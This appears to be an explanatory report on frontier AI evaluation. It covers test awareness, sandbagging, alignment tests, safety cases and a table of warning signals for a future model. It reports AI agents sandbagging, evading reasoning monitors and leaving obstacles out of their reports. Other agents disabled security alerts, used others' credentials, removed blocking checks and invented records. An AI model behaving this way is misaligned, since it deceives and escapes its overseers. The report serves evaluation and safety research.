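Developers try to make tests harder for models to recognise, but a newer model may easily recognise a test that an older one did not. OpenAI now also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the middle. If the work involves tools, a separate model simulates the tools' responses. Small inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the conversation is a test.

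Safety measures can make this problem worse. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, temporarily stopped many of the tests that gave models internet access. This was sensible, since three organisations had suffered real intrusions. But an agent given a difficult task and no internet connection has a fairly good clue that it is being tested.

### Models that hold back

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. It makes a capability rating less reliable than awareness alone does, because evaluators who rule out a capability assume that the model tried. In the earlier example with 100 models, suppose five of the ten dangerous ones failed the test on purpose. A model that failed would then have a 7.7% chance of being dangerous (5 out of 65). If all ten had tried, that chance would have been zero.

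A model that underperforms because testers told it to is unremarkable, and OpenAI lists this among the examples for its lowest tier of loss of control. Evidence that a released model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, without being told to would be much more worrying and much harder to get. The GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than their predecessor on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability, and thezvi wonders whether they were sandbagging, though he says this is more a general worry than a reading of those scores. Stronger refusals, a change in training or chance could also produce a small drop.

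Testers have some ways to catch a model that deliberately underperforms. They can look for strange patterns, such as a model failing easy questions while answering hard ones. They can also train a copy of the model on a handful of correct solutions. If the copy's score then rises sharply, the model probably had the skill already, since a few examples are not enough to teach it. Neither method works well on the hardest tasks, where there may be no easy questions and nobody knows the correct solutions.

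If GPT-8 could recognise tests and deliberately underperform, low scores would offer almost no reassurance. High scores would still be evidence of capability, because a model can't produce a working exploit without the skill to do so.

### The model that OpenAI held back

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a release decision can't depend on a capability rating alone. OpenAI had already sold GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, so it could presumably have sold a similar model with similar safeguards too. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's propensities, since it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation in alignment tests.

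These tests had become a large part of OpenAI's procedure. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on whether agents respect warnings, how they treat a user when a search tool is broken, and whether they resist a honeypot (a planted temptation) while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, contributed outside tests.

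GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes. The new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. He seems right, since the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model recognises more of the tests.

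### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI has responded partly by checking models earlier. During training, monitors flag suspicious behaviour, and OpenAI tracks the number of flags at each step to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. It also monitors models in use inside the company. One agent there failed in a way that a test designer would have had trouble inventing. After a user told it not to send Slack messages, it switched off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them too.

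OpenAI uses other AI agents as auditors to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. These agents repeatedly change a task to see what makes a model misbehave. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how the company also tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents in which agents try to evade or disable them.

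OpenAI wants to gather evidence of this kind into safety cases, documented arguments like the one Google requires for harmful manipulation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments. A capability threshold lets a developer go ahead with a model until a test gives cause for concern. A safety case reverses the burden of proof because the developer must first show that the risk is acceptable, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

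According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can argue that a model is safe in three ways: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Developers can no longer make the first argument for cyberattacks, and the developer of a GPT-8 probably couldn't make it in other fields either. That developer would have to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, both of which are harder to demonstrate than failure on a capability test.

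OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring something nobody predicted, whereas aviation engineers know fairly well how a new aircraft will behave. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

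Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer would have to establish about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Training must not have rewarded subversion, strong tests must have found no tendency towards it, the model must never have attempted it inside the company, and monitors must be able to detect reasoning about it. OpenAI would struggle to show that monitors can detect this reasoning while its newest model gets better at evading them. Showing that training did not reward subversion also looks difficult, since OpenAI's training had rewarded an agent for getting around a restriction before the July attack.

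An outside tester who can only send prompts to a finished model can't check most of this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. This would address a weakness of safety cases, which are written by the company with the most to gain from a release. It would work only if the evaluators could publish bad news without the company's approval.

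### Signals to watch in a GPT-8

The table lists the results that should worry people about a GPT-8. The published alarm levels come from OpenAI, except the one for persuasion, which comes from Google. Levels marked "inferred" are suggestions based on gaps in current tests, and no developer has adopted them.

| Capability | Current test | Latest reading | Result that should raise the alarm | Main weakness of the test |
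|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Laboratory trials with novices; planning exercises with experts | No clear gain for novices with 2025 models; no model yet judged equal to a world-leading specialist | Published: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new agent with the model, or the model completes the laboratory cycle alone. Inferred: a third of novices finish the core steps for building a harmless virus | Few participants, and nobody builds the experts' designs |
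| Cyberattack | Simulated company networks | GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 times out of 12 | Published: Critical, which Astra has already reached. Inferred: repeated success against a skilled security team with its own AI tools | No human defenders |
| Persuasion | Single conversations with volunteers | Ahead of expert humans, but most of the effect fades within months | Published: systematic and substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Inferred: trained staff often give an impostor access, or months of use shift opinions for good | Small, legitimate requests to people who agreed to take part |
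| Long unsupervised work | Time horizon at 50% success | About a working week on tidy tasks, but about two hours on OpenAI's own research | Published: no level in hours. Inferred: 80% success on real projects that take a person a month | Clear instructions, and many human times are estimates |
| Action outside human control | Simulations in which an agent could attack targets outside its task | GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29% of runs, with its cyber filters off | Published, but exploratory: monitors cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. Inferred: a separate record shows violations that the usual monitors missed | The model may recognise the test |
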